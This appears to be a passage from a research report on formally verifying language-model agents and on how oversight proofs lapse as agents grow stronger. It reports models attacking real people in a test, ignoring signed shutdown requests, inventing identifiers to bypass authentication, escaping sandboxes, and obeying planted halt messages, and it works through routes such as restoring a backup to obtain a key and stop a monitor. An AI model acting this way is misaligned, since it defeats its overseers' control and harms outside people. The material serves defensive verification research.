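Failures in tests are still informative. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when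 the model believes that nothing is real. Good behaviour under the same belief is weaker evidence, because an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test would also pass.

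## Language-model agents under formal checks and in use

Solvers cannot yet handle the networks behind language models, which have billions of weights. When a language model chooses the agent's actions, engineers instead check the plan it writes, the workflow that calls it, or the tools it can use.

Suppose a language model runs the original maintenance agent and begins by writing the plan "open, work, close".

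| What the engineer checks | What a clean result covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The written plan | That plan, if the agent follows it | The agent may do something else |
| The workflow graph | Every route through the graph | A single step may hide several actions |
| The tools, used in any order | Every plan that any language model could carry out with them | A tool may have an effect that nobody modelled |

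Only a check of the agent's tools supports a claim about all its plans. A language model's next action depends on its weights, its instructions, the text it has read and often chance. A check of the tools leaves these out and, like the transition systems in earlier sections, treats every permitted action as possible at every step. If no sequence of permitted actions stops the monitor, that result holds for any language model.

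### Checking a written plan

Most language-model agents write their plans in ordinary language, which a model checker can't process without translation. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models turn each planning problem and its proposed plan into a transition system, and write the goal in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The model checker NuSMV then tested whether the plan reached the goal. For comparison, the researchers asked the same language models directly whether each plan was valid.

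| Method | No verdict because the translation failed | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 translates, NuSMV checks | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 answers directly | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o translates, NuSMV checks | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o answers directly | 0% | 80.4% |

If failed translations count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with the model checker falls to about 89 percent. NuSMV checks its input correctly, but adding it made the results worse because the translated plans were sometimes wrong. Some translated plans passed although they did not fully match the originals. Both language models are now old, and newer ones probably translate better, but a pass still depends on the translation.

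An agent can avoid this step by writing its plan in a formal language from the start. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language in which a plan can branch on the results of earlier tool calls. Before the agent calls any tool, the verifier Dafny checks that every call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every branch obeys the operator's rules. In one example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that none of its flights has departed. Dafny rejects a plan that looks up the reservation, checks that it is less than a day old and then cancels it, because the plan never checks whether a flight has departed.

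The language model may still depart from the verified plan while carrying it out. He and colleagues therefore run a second program that checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any violation. On 207 tasks, agents based on four language models never broke a rule, while the best alternative method complied in at most 93 percent of cases. The second program would have guaranteed compliance even with an unverified plan. The verified plan mainly helps the agent finish the task, because it shows what to do after a blocked call. He and colleagues report success rates 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best alternative.

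### Checking the workflow

Developers often build an agent as a graph whose nodes are language-model calls, tools, decisions about which node to run next, and human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts this graph from agents written in four common frameworks and searches it for faults. A graph with 5,000 nodes takes about a tenth of a second.

They tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. Five had structural defects, such as a step with no way forward, and ten had no human approval step. These figures show that the tool finds such faults, but they don't measure how common the faults are in practice. In one workflow, the agent could draft an email without the required human review. Ten random runs happened to avoid this route, but the graph search found it.

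The basic approval check only tests whether the graph contains an approval step anywhere. A stricter option, which is more useful for oversight, deletes every approval step and then tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. In the maintenance workflow, if the agent can still reach fetch after this deletion, some route to fetch bypasses the approver.

The result also depends on the labels being right. For one framework, the tool identifies human steps by looking for "human" in their names, so it would count a step called "human_review" as an approval even if that step called another language model.

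Xavier and colleagues warn that the guarantee may no longer hold if the agent's graph changes while the agent is running. A single step in a graph, such as one labelled "run script", can also hide several actions.

### Treating the language model as an arbitrary chooser

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats the language model as an adversary that may request any tool call at any time, instead of modeling its behavior. Metere assumes only that the surrounding software can intercept each request before it takes effect. Similarly, *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) combines everything unpredictable into one arbitrary sequence, including the model's outputs, random numbers, human decisions, clock readings and the order in which agents act. A proof that covers every such sequence therefore applies whichever language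 model is used.

Metere's method checks sequences of calls up to a fixed length. With ten permitted kinds of call and one category for everything else, there are 11⁸ (about 214 million) sequences of eight calls, and a program can check them all. Each additional call multiplies the number by eleven, so there are more than 10²⁰ sequences of twenty calls.

Counting states instead of sequences can remove this limit. The original maintenance agent has five actions, which give 390,625 sequences of eight actions, but the sequences that can run lead to only twelve different states.

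The property Metere checks is also weaker than non-interference. It requires the agent to use only the kinds of access on an approved list. If the list includes writing files, an agent can overwrite the monitor's settings and still satisfy the property. The engineer needs a separate proof that no permitted write can turn the monitor off.

This kind of proof is feasible when each tool does one well-defined thing, such as issuing a refund, but much harder when the agent has a command line. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found none that applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software projects that take hundreds of actions. The verified systems handled between 5 and 30 actions. An invariant could cover hundreds of actions as easily as five, but someone would first have to describe what each action can change.

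### Enforcing rules one call at a time

An operator can also narrow the set of possible plans by blocking calls that break written rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a program that does this while the language model is writing the call. A solver checks whether adding the call to the agent's run so far would break a rule. If it would, the language model has to write a different call.

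One rule requires a shop's agent to confirm a customer's identity before looking up an order, and another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The researchers tested these and similar rules on 165 ordinary customer-service tasks and 34 tasks in which the user tried to get the agent to do something forbidden.

| Model | Followed every rule, without and with Agent-C | Also completed the ordinary task, without and with Agent-C |
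|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |

The averages combine two kinds of task with very different results. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93 percent of ordinary shop tasks but in only 24 percent of tasks with a hostile user.

The scores of 100 percent follow from the design, because a call that breaks a rule never runs. Blocking calls did not make the agents less useful, which is the more informative result.

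Enforcing a rule changes the transition system that the engineer has to verify. For example, requiring a person to approve every use of the key turns the original maintenance model into the repaired one. The engineer still has to prove that the enforced rules keep the monitor running. Forbidding only the `stop` action is not enough if a full disk crashes the monitor, as in the earlier example.

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies logic after a run has ended. A language model answers small factual questions about the record, and a solver combines the answers. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booking starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but the hotel booking starts on 15 March and the flight arrives on the 16th. The language model only has to find the prices and dates, and the solver detects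 that the dates break the rule.

Across three benchmarks and seven agent models, this method was on average 16.6 percent more accurate than asking a language model to judge the whole run. However, the researchers took the majority vote of three language models as the correct answer, and one of the three, Claude 4.5 Opus, was also the judge in the main comparison. The accuracy figures measure agreement with language models, which may share the judge's mistakes.

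A check after the run also comes too late to prevent an agent from stopping the monitor. It depends on a complete record, and an agent that stops the monitor early may leave no record of what it did next.

### Rules that lose their meaning in translation

All these methods need someone to translate the operator's rules into logic, and the translation can be grammatically correct without meaning what the operator intended. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. It produced valid syntax 96.1 percent of the time but the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. These rates are probably out of date, since current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, but a solver still cannot detect when a well-formed rule has the wrong meaning.

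People make such mistakes too. One example policy in *Agentproof* is meant to ensure that software deployments have approval. Its formal version requires an approval after each deployment and before the next, so an agent can deploy first and ask for approval afterwards.

The same mistake would undo the repair to the maintenance model. If the rule for the key were "after fetch, a person must approve before the next fetch", the plan "open, fetch, stop" would break no rule, because it uses fetch only once. A solver could correctly prove that every permitted plan follows the rule, but the agent could still stop the monitor.

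One way to catch this error is to test the formal rule on a few plans it should reject. The plan "deploy, approve" would have passed, exposing the error. He and colleagues instead have a language model draft the rules. People then check the draft against the written policy clause by clause, correcting it and adding any missing rules.

Kamath and colleagues tested rules written entirely by Claude Sonnet 4.5. With these rules, as with hand-written ones, the agent complied fully and completed 42.1 percent of tasks. This is encouraging, but the comparison used only ordinary shop tasks. A rule that is too loose may cause no trouble until a hostile user, or an agent with a reason to interfere, exploits it.

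### An action missing from the model

Even correct rules protect only against actions that someone has modelled. In the repaired maintenance model, fetch needs an approval that the agent cannot supply, so the agent never gets the key. But the real server might also have a "restore backup" command, and an old backup might contain a copy of the key.

| Action | Needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| restore | w | k becomes true |

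The agent can now open the window, restore the backup and stop the monitor. Nobody approves anything, and the agent never uses fetch.

If the engineer's model leaves out restore, every check still passes, including the one for the invariant "a is false, k is false and m is true". An independent checker would correctly accept that invariant as a certificate, because it is valid for the model. But it establishes nothing about this server, where the agent can stop the monitor in three steps. Raising the bound would not help, since the proof already covers plans of every length.

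The proof applies to the server only if the model allows everything the server allows. Restore breaks this condition because it gives the agent the key without approval, which no action in the model does. Once the engineer adds restore to the model, a bounded check finds the interfering plan at three steps. Removing keys from the backups would repair the server, and the old invariant would hold again, with restore included in the check.

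Something other than the agent may cause the missing event. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other process changes the data the agent's tools use. If a scheduled job restores the backup every night, the agent can wait for the restore, then open the window and stop the monitor. The engineer therefore also has to model scheduled jobs, other agents and administrators, and allow them to act at any point.

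A program can sometimes detect the mismatch while the agent is running. He and colleagues compare each tool's result with its description and end the run if the two don't match, because the earlier verification can no longer be trusted. On the maintenance server, if restore were described as leaving the agent's access unchanged, the check would fail as soon as the agent had the key, before it could use stop. This works only if the program can detect that the agent has the key.

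Agents may be more likely to find such gaps when a filter blocks their usual route. In an experiment by Dantas and colleagues with two open-weight models, a filter blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check. This is a single study of fairly small models, and Agent-C's agents completed more tasks with enforcement than without it. But a maintenance agent that cannot use fetch has the same reason to try restore.

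### Shutdown requests

Tests of agents in use show which actions and channels a verifier's model would need. *ShutdownMod*, the method that inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work, covers seven language models. The researchers used 50 tasks or recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions). They inserted each request at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The six requests were:

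- a plain instruction to stop,
- an emergency halt from a human overseer,
- a production incident that needed the agent's resources,
- a scheduled shutdown,
- a cancelled task,
- a warning that the agent had almost used up its token budget.

All the requests to stop were genuine, and the agent could confirm this by checking a digital signature. The models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed the request. Some agents gave finishing or submitting their work first as the reason.

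The researchers also ran tests without the signature check. In some, they planted the emergency halt in files and query results that the agent read during its task. The correct response was to ignore it and continue the task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
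| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine requests to stop, but anyone who could write to its files could probably stop it too. Qwen 3.8 ignored every planted request and almost half of the genuine ones.

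A formal check of this setup would fail for all seven models, including Fable 5, which always stopped on Terminal-Bench 2 when it could check signatures. The agent can respond to a request by stopping, postponing, refusing or issuing its next command. If the verifier assumes the language model could choose any of these, there is a one-step counterexample in which the agent continues working.

To prove that shutdown works, the operator needs a way to end the agent's process that doesn't depend on the agent's answer. The formal model must then include every action that could interfere with shutdown, such as changing the program that ends the process or starting a copy of the agent on another machine.

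### Agents that left their test environments

In the AISI sandbox experiment described earlier, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in most runs to try to break out of the weakest sandbox. Some of its attempts succeeded, so the sandbox was not secure, and the refusals are evidence only about what the model tends to choose. A verifier's formal model would have needed an action for each way out available to the agent. A check of that formal model would then have found an escape whichever language model was running.

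Anthropic's search of its transcripts, described earlier, found four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems over the internet during security tests. If a formal model of those tests had included only the test machines, no action in it would have reached an outside system, so a check for outside break-ins would have passed. To find the danger, the engineer would have had to include outgoing connections and treat every system at the other end as something the agent might change.

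## How certified bounds age as search power grows

A formal model that includes outgoing connections may be accurate when the engineer finishes it. If the operator installs a stronger language model a few months later, the engineer has to decide which of the old results still apply, because a proof that is still correct may no longer cover the agent in use.

### What stronger search does to each result

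Suppose the server, the agent's actions and their costs stay as modelled, and only the planner changes.

| Result | Example from the maintenance model | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|
| No interfering plan exists | Repaired model, where fetch needs an approval | No change in the planner can end it |
| No interfering plan has k steps or fewer | Original model, k = 2 | The planner can take more than k steps |
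| No interfering plan costs less than B | Original model with fetch costing 5, B = 7 | The planner can spend B or more |
| This planner would not return an interfering plan | A planner that always returns the shortest way to do the task | A new planner, goal or start state |
| A planner with this much computation would not find the plan | A level-by-level search that can store four states | More computation, or a better search method |

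The last result is the most fragile because the interfering plan exists and may be short. In the example, doubling the memory to eight states is enough for the planner to find it, since only eight states lie within three steps of the start. Forecasts of rare failures from test results have a similar weakness. They apply to one trained model, so the engineer has to repeat them for the next.

### How many steps more computation buys

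If a planner has b choices at every step, there are bᵈ sequences of d steps. Suppose it has enough computation to examine all of them, and the operator then multiplies that computation by c. The planner can now examine c · bᵈ sequences, which is every sequence of

d + log c / log b

steps. The number of steps gained does not depend on how far the planner could search before.

| Choices per step | Steps gained from 10 times the computation | From 1,000 times | From 1,000,000 times |
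|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 17 | 34 |

When a planner has ten choices per step, doubling its search depth from six steps to twelve takes a million times as much computation, so adding computation alone is a slow way to search beyond the depth a bound covers.

A trained network can rank a planner's choices so that the planner explores only the most promising ones. This lowers its effective branching, which is the average number of choices it explores at each step. A planner that examines a million sequences can look six steps ahead with an effective branching of 10, and 34 steps ahead with an effective branching of 1.5. Better training could therefore add 28 steps with no extra computation during planning.

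The guided planner may miss an interfering plan, but it needs to find only one. To prove that no such plan exists, a verifier has to show that every branch is harmless, even those that look unpromising.

The formula can also greatly underestimate a planner, because it counts sequences, and many sequences lead to the same state. In the maintenance model with the 20-bit counter, the shortest interfering plan has more than a million steps, but the model has only 16.8 million states. A program that records which states it has visited, and visits a million per second, can search them all in 17 seconds. The formula helps explain why a computation claim may lapse, but engineers cannot use it to predict how long one will last.

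### Tools that shorten plans or make them cheaper

So far we have assumed that the set of actions available to the agent stays the same. In practice, operators give agents new tools, and stronger agents find more efficient ways to use the old ones.

The cheapest interfering plan in the original maintenance model costs 7, of which fetching the key accounts for 5. If a new tool reduces that to 2, the same plan costs 4. An operator who relied on the certificate for B = 7 to limit the agent to a cost of 6 would no longer be protected, because the agent could stop the monitor within that limit.

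If someone gives the checker the new cost, it will reject the old certificate, which includes the condition that an agent holding the key has spent at least 6. The agent can now hold the key after spending 3. A new certificate, with minimum totals of 3 for holding the key and 4 for stopping the monitor, supports only a budget below 4.

How quickly resource requirements fall depends on who sets them. If the operator deducts five units from a quota for each use of the key, that requirement stays at five until the operator changes it. If the requirement is the computation the agent needs to work out how to get the key, it may fall with every new model.

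Tools can shorten plans too. If one call can carry out up to four modelled actions, a proof that covers twelve actions covers only three calls. Such a tool multiplies the planner's reach, while more computation only adds steps to it. An invariant still holds if the new tool only combines actions already in the model, because each of those actions preserves it.

### If plan length follows task length

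Measurements of how fast agents improve come mostly from tasks, not from searches for interfering plans. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for a task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

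A proof that covers plans of up to 500 steps leaves a tenfold margin over an agent that can manage 50. If the length of plan an agent can manage grows in proportion to its time horizon, that margin is gone after log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings of the time horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about a year.

| Doubling time | Twofold margin lasts | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
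|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 23 months | 47 months |

METR (2026) gives the slower rate for its original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. An engineer who relied on that rate would have expected a tenfold margin to last almost twice as long as it does at the current rate.

The growth rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an engineer used the horizon to estimate the agent's current reach, a supposed tenfold margin might really be fourfold and last eight months, or twenty-three-fold and last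 sixteen.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it would be to put an expiry date on a proof. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although it comes from different tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, growing from the low end of that interval to the high end would take thirteen months, which is longer than a tenfold margin lasts.

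### Why plan length may not follow task length

A time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how many actions an agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents often take fewer actions than people do, for example by writing a program in one go. A three-step plan to interfere with oversight may still take an expert a week to work out if one step exploits an unknown flaw in the approval software. Whether an agent can find such a plan depends heavily on its time horizon and hardly at all on the step bound.

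A plan with many steps can also be a short task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because someone could divide them among many workers. By the same reasoning, filling the 20-bit counter takes about a million steps but is a very short task, since a programmer can write the loop in a minute. An agent with a time horizon of a few minutes could carry out that plan.

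A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. So going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones. The best models passed the easier range some time ago, so this is more a warning against extrapolating from older data than a reason to expect a slowdown now.

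A 50 percent success rate is also the wrong threshold for safety. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can sometimes complete tasks well beyond its horizon. If it has a one in ten chance of carrying out an interfering plan, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A safety margin based on the 50 percent horizon therefore runs out earlier than calculated.

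Other evidence suggests that the trend overstates what agents can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He extends METR's results using another benchmark index and estimates that, in September 2026, the longest task AI could complete 80 percent of the time was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also argues that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend.

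Slower growth would make a margin last longer. But much interference with oversight looks more like METR's tasks than like messy office work, because an agent can immediately test whether the monitor is still running. Persuading an administrator to approve something is less like those tasks, and results on software tasks provide little evidence of how well an agent could do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still lag on tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

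Growth could also speed up as AI takes over more AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The 3.6-month doubling time probably reflects some of this speed-up already, so halving it would count part of the speed-up twice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine the finding closely.

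### Verifiers get stronger too

AI also helps people write proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. For example, verifying the core of a small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

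The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these tests that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. More than 2 to the power 500,000,000 inputs fit under that limit, so the proofs must rely on general arguments rather than checking each input. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

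These proofs rule out crashes rather than interfering plans, but oversight also depends on ordinary software. In the repaired maintenance model, fetch is assumed not to run without an approval, and a memory error in the program that checks approvals could make that assumption false. A proof ruling out such errors would support the maintenance model, but it would have to match the machine the program runs on. Claude's proofs apply to a model of RISC-V processors running Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are more widely used. Experts are building the verification framework with help from frontier models.

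Writing long proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to produce 13 million lines of computer-checked proof, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. For oversight, people still have to decide what to prove and whether the formal model leaves anything out.

SAT solvers are improving as well. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave language-model agents five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and had the agents rewrite the code over 70 rounds, using only the 2024 problems for feedback. The best new solver solved 347 of the 2025 problems, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same computers. The new solvers were also faster on formulas with no solution, the kind a verifier must handle to prove that no plan exists.

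Eleven of the rewritten solvers crashed on part of the test set, and four gave wrong results or proofs that failed an automated check. Engineers who use such solvers should therefore require a certificate for every "no plan" answer.

If an agent's plans double in length every few months, faster solvers alone will not keep a step bound longer than those plans. In Biere and colleagues' fifteen-user circuit, one solver took 168 times as long to check ten steps as to check five, so each extra step multiplied the time by about 2.8 on average. At that rate, a solver ten times as fast would check only two more steps in the same time. Checking twenty steps in the time it took to check ten would require a solver about 28,000 times as fast.

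A verifier can avoid raising the bound each time search power grows by finding an invariant that rules out interfering plans of every length. Language models can help find one even if they are unreliable, because a solver can test each candidate and a wrong one only wastes time. But this works only when no interfering plan exists. If one does, the engineer has to change the system or limit what the agent can do.

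### Limits that the operator enforces

A proof that covers plans of up to k steps stays useful, however clever the agent becomes, if the server refuses to carry out step k + 1. The operator can also enforce a cost budget by keeping the record of costs where the agent cannot change it. For Claude's library proofs, the equivalent is to refuse any file of 64 megabytes or more, which causes little disruption because few files are that large.

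Only a limit on the number or cost of executed actions matches what the proof covers. A cap on computation fails when a better search method finds longer plans with the same computation, and a cap on how many steps ahead the planner looks fails if it searches again after each action. The limit must apply to all copies of the agent together, since ten copies with k steps each can take 10 × k steps on the same server.

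In the maintenance model, such a limit is practical only if the job takes fewer steps than the interfering plan. Suppose the whole job is "open, work, close", which takes three steps. The interfering plan also takes three, so any limit that blocks it also blocks the job. With a limit of two, the agent can open the window and do the work but cannot close the window. Unless the server resets itself, the next session begins with the window open, and the agent can then run fetch and stop within the two-step limit.

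A cost limit does better because the two plans have different prices. The job costs 3.

| Cost of fetch | Cheapest interfering plan | Budgets that allow the job and block interference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 3 to 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | none |

An operator who sets a budget of 3 is safe in the first two cases. An operator who sets it at 6, to leave room for extra work, loses that protection once the price of the key falls to 2. In the last case, the operator has to raise the price of the key or require approval for it.

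There is little direct evidence of how much such limits reduce performance. METR gives its test runs a token limit and a time limit, then checks whether the model had enough tokens, presumably because a tight limit would make it look weaker than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its token limit in Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests, so it would probably have solved fewer tasks with a lower one. In the SAT experiments, the rewritten solvers kept solving problems between 1,000 and 4,000 seconds while the competition winners levelled off, so a 1,000-second limit would have reduced the rewritten solvers' totals more.

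These limits all apply to computation, so they give only a rough idea of how a cap on actions would work. Kamath and colleagues found that blocking rule-breaking calls did not make agents less useful. A cap on a whole session is harsher because it also stops harmless work.

The loss depends on the kind of work. An agent can spread a thousand separate one-hour problems over many short sessions and lose almost nothing. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent that forgot everything between sessions would do badly at this.

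The agent can keep its notes between sessions, though, provided they don't contain the key, because the proof covers every planner, whatever it knows. Only the server has to return to the modelled start state, with the window shut and the agent not holding the key. Any repair to the server has to survive the reset without changing anything else the proof relies on.

If useful plans lengthen as fast as time horizons, a cap on plan length set at ten times today's longest job blocks no work now but will start to in about a year. The operator then has to split the work into shorter jobs, have the engineer prove a higher bound, or accept that the agent will do less than it could.
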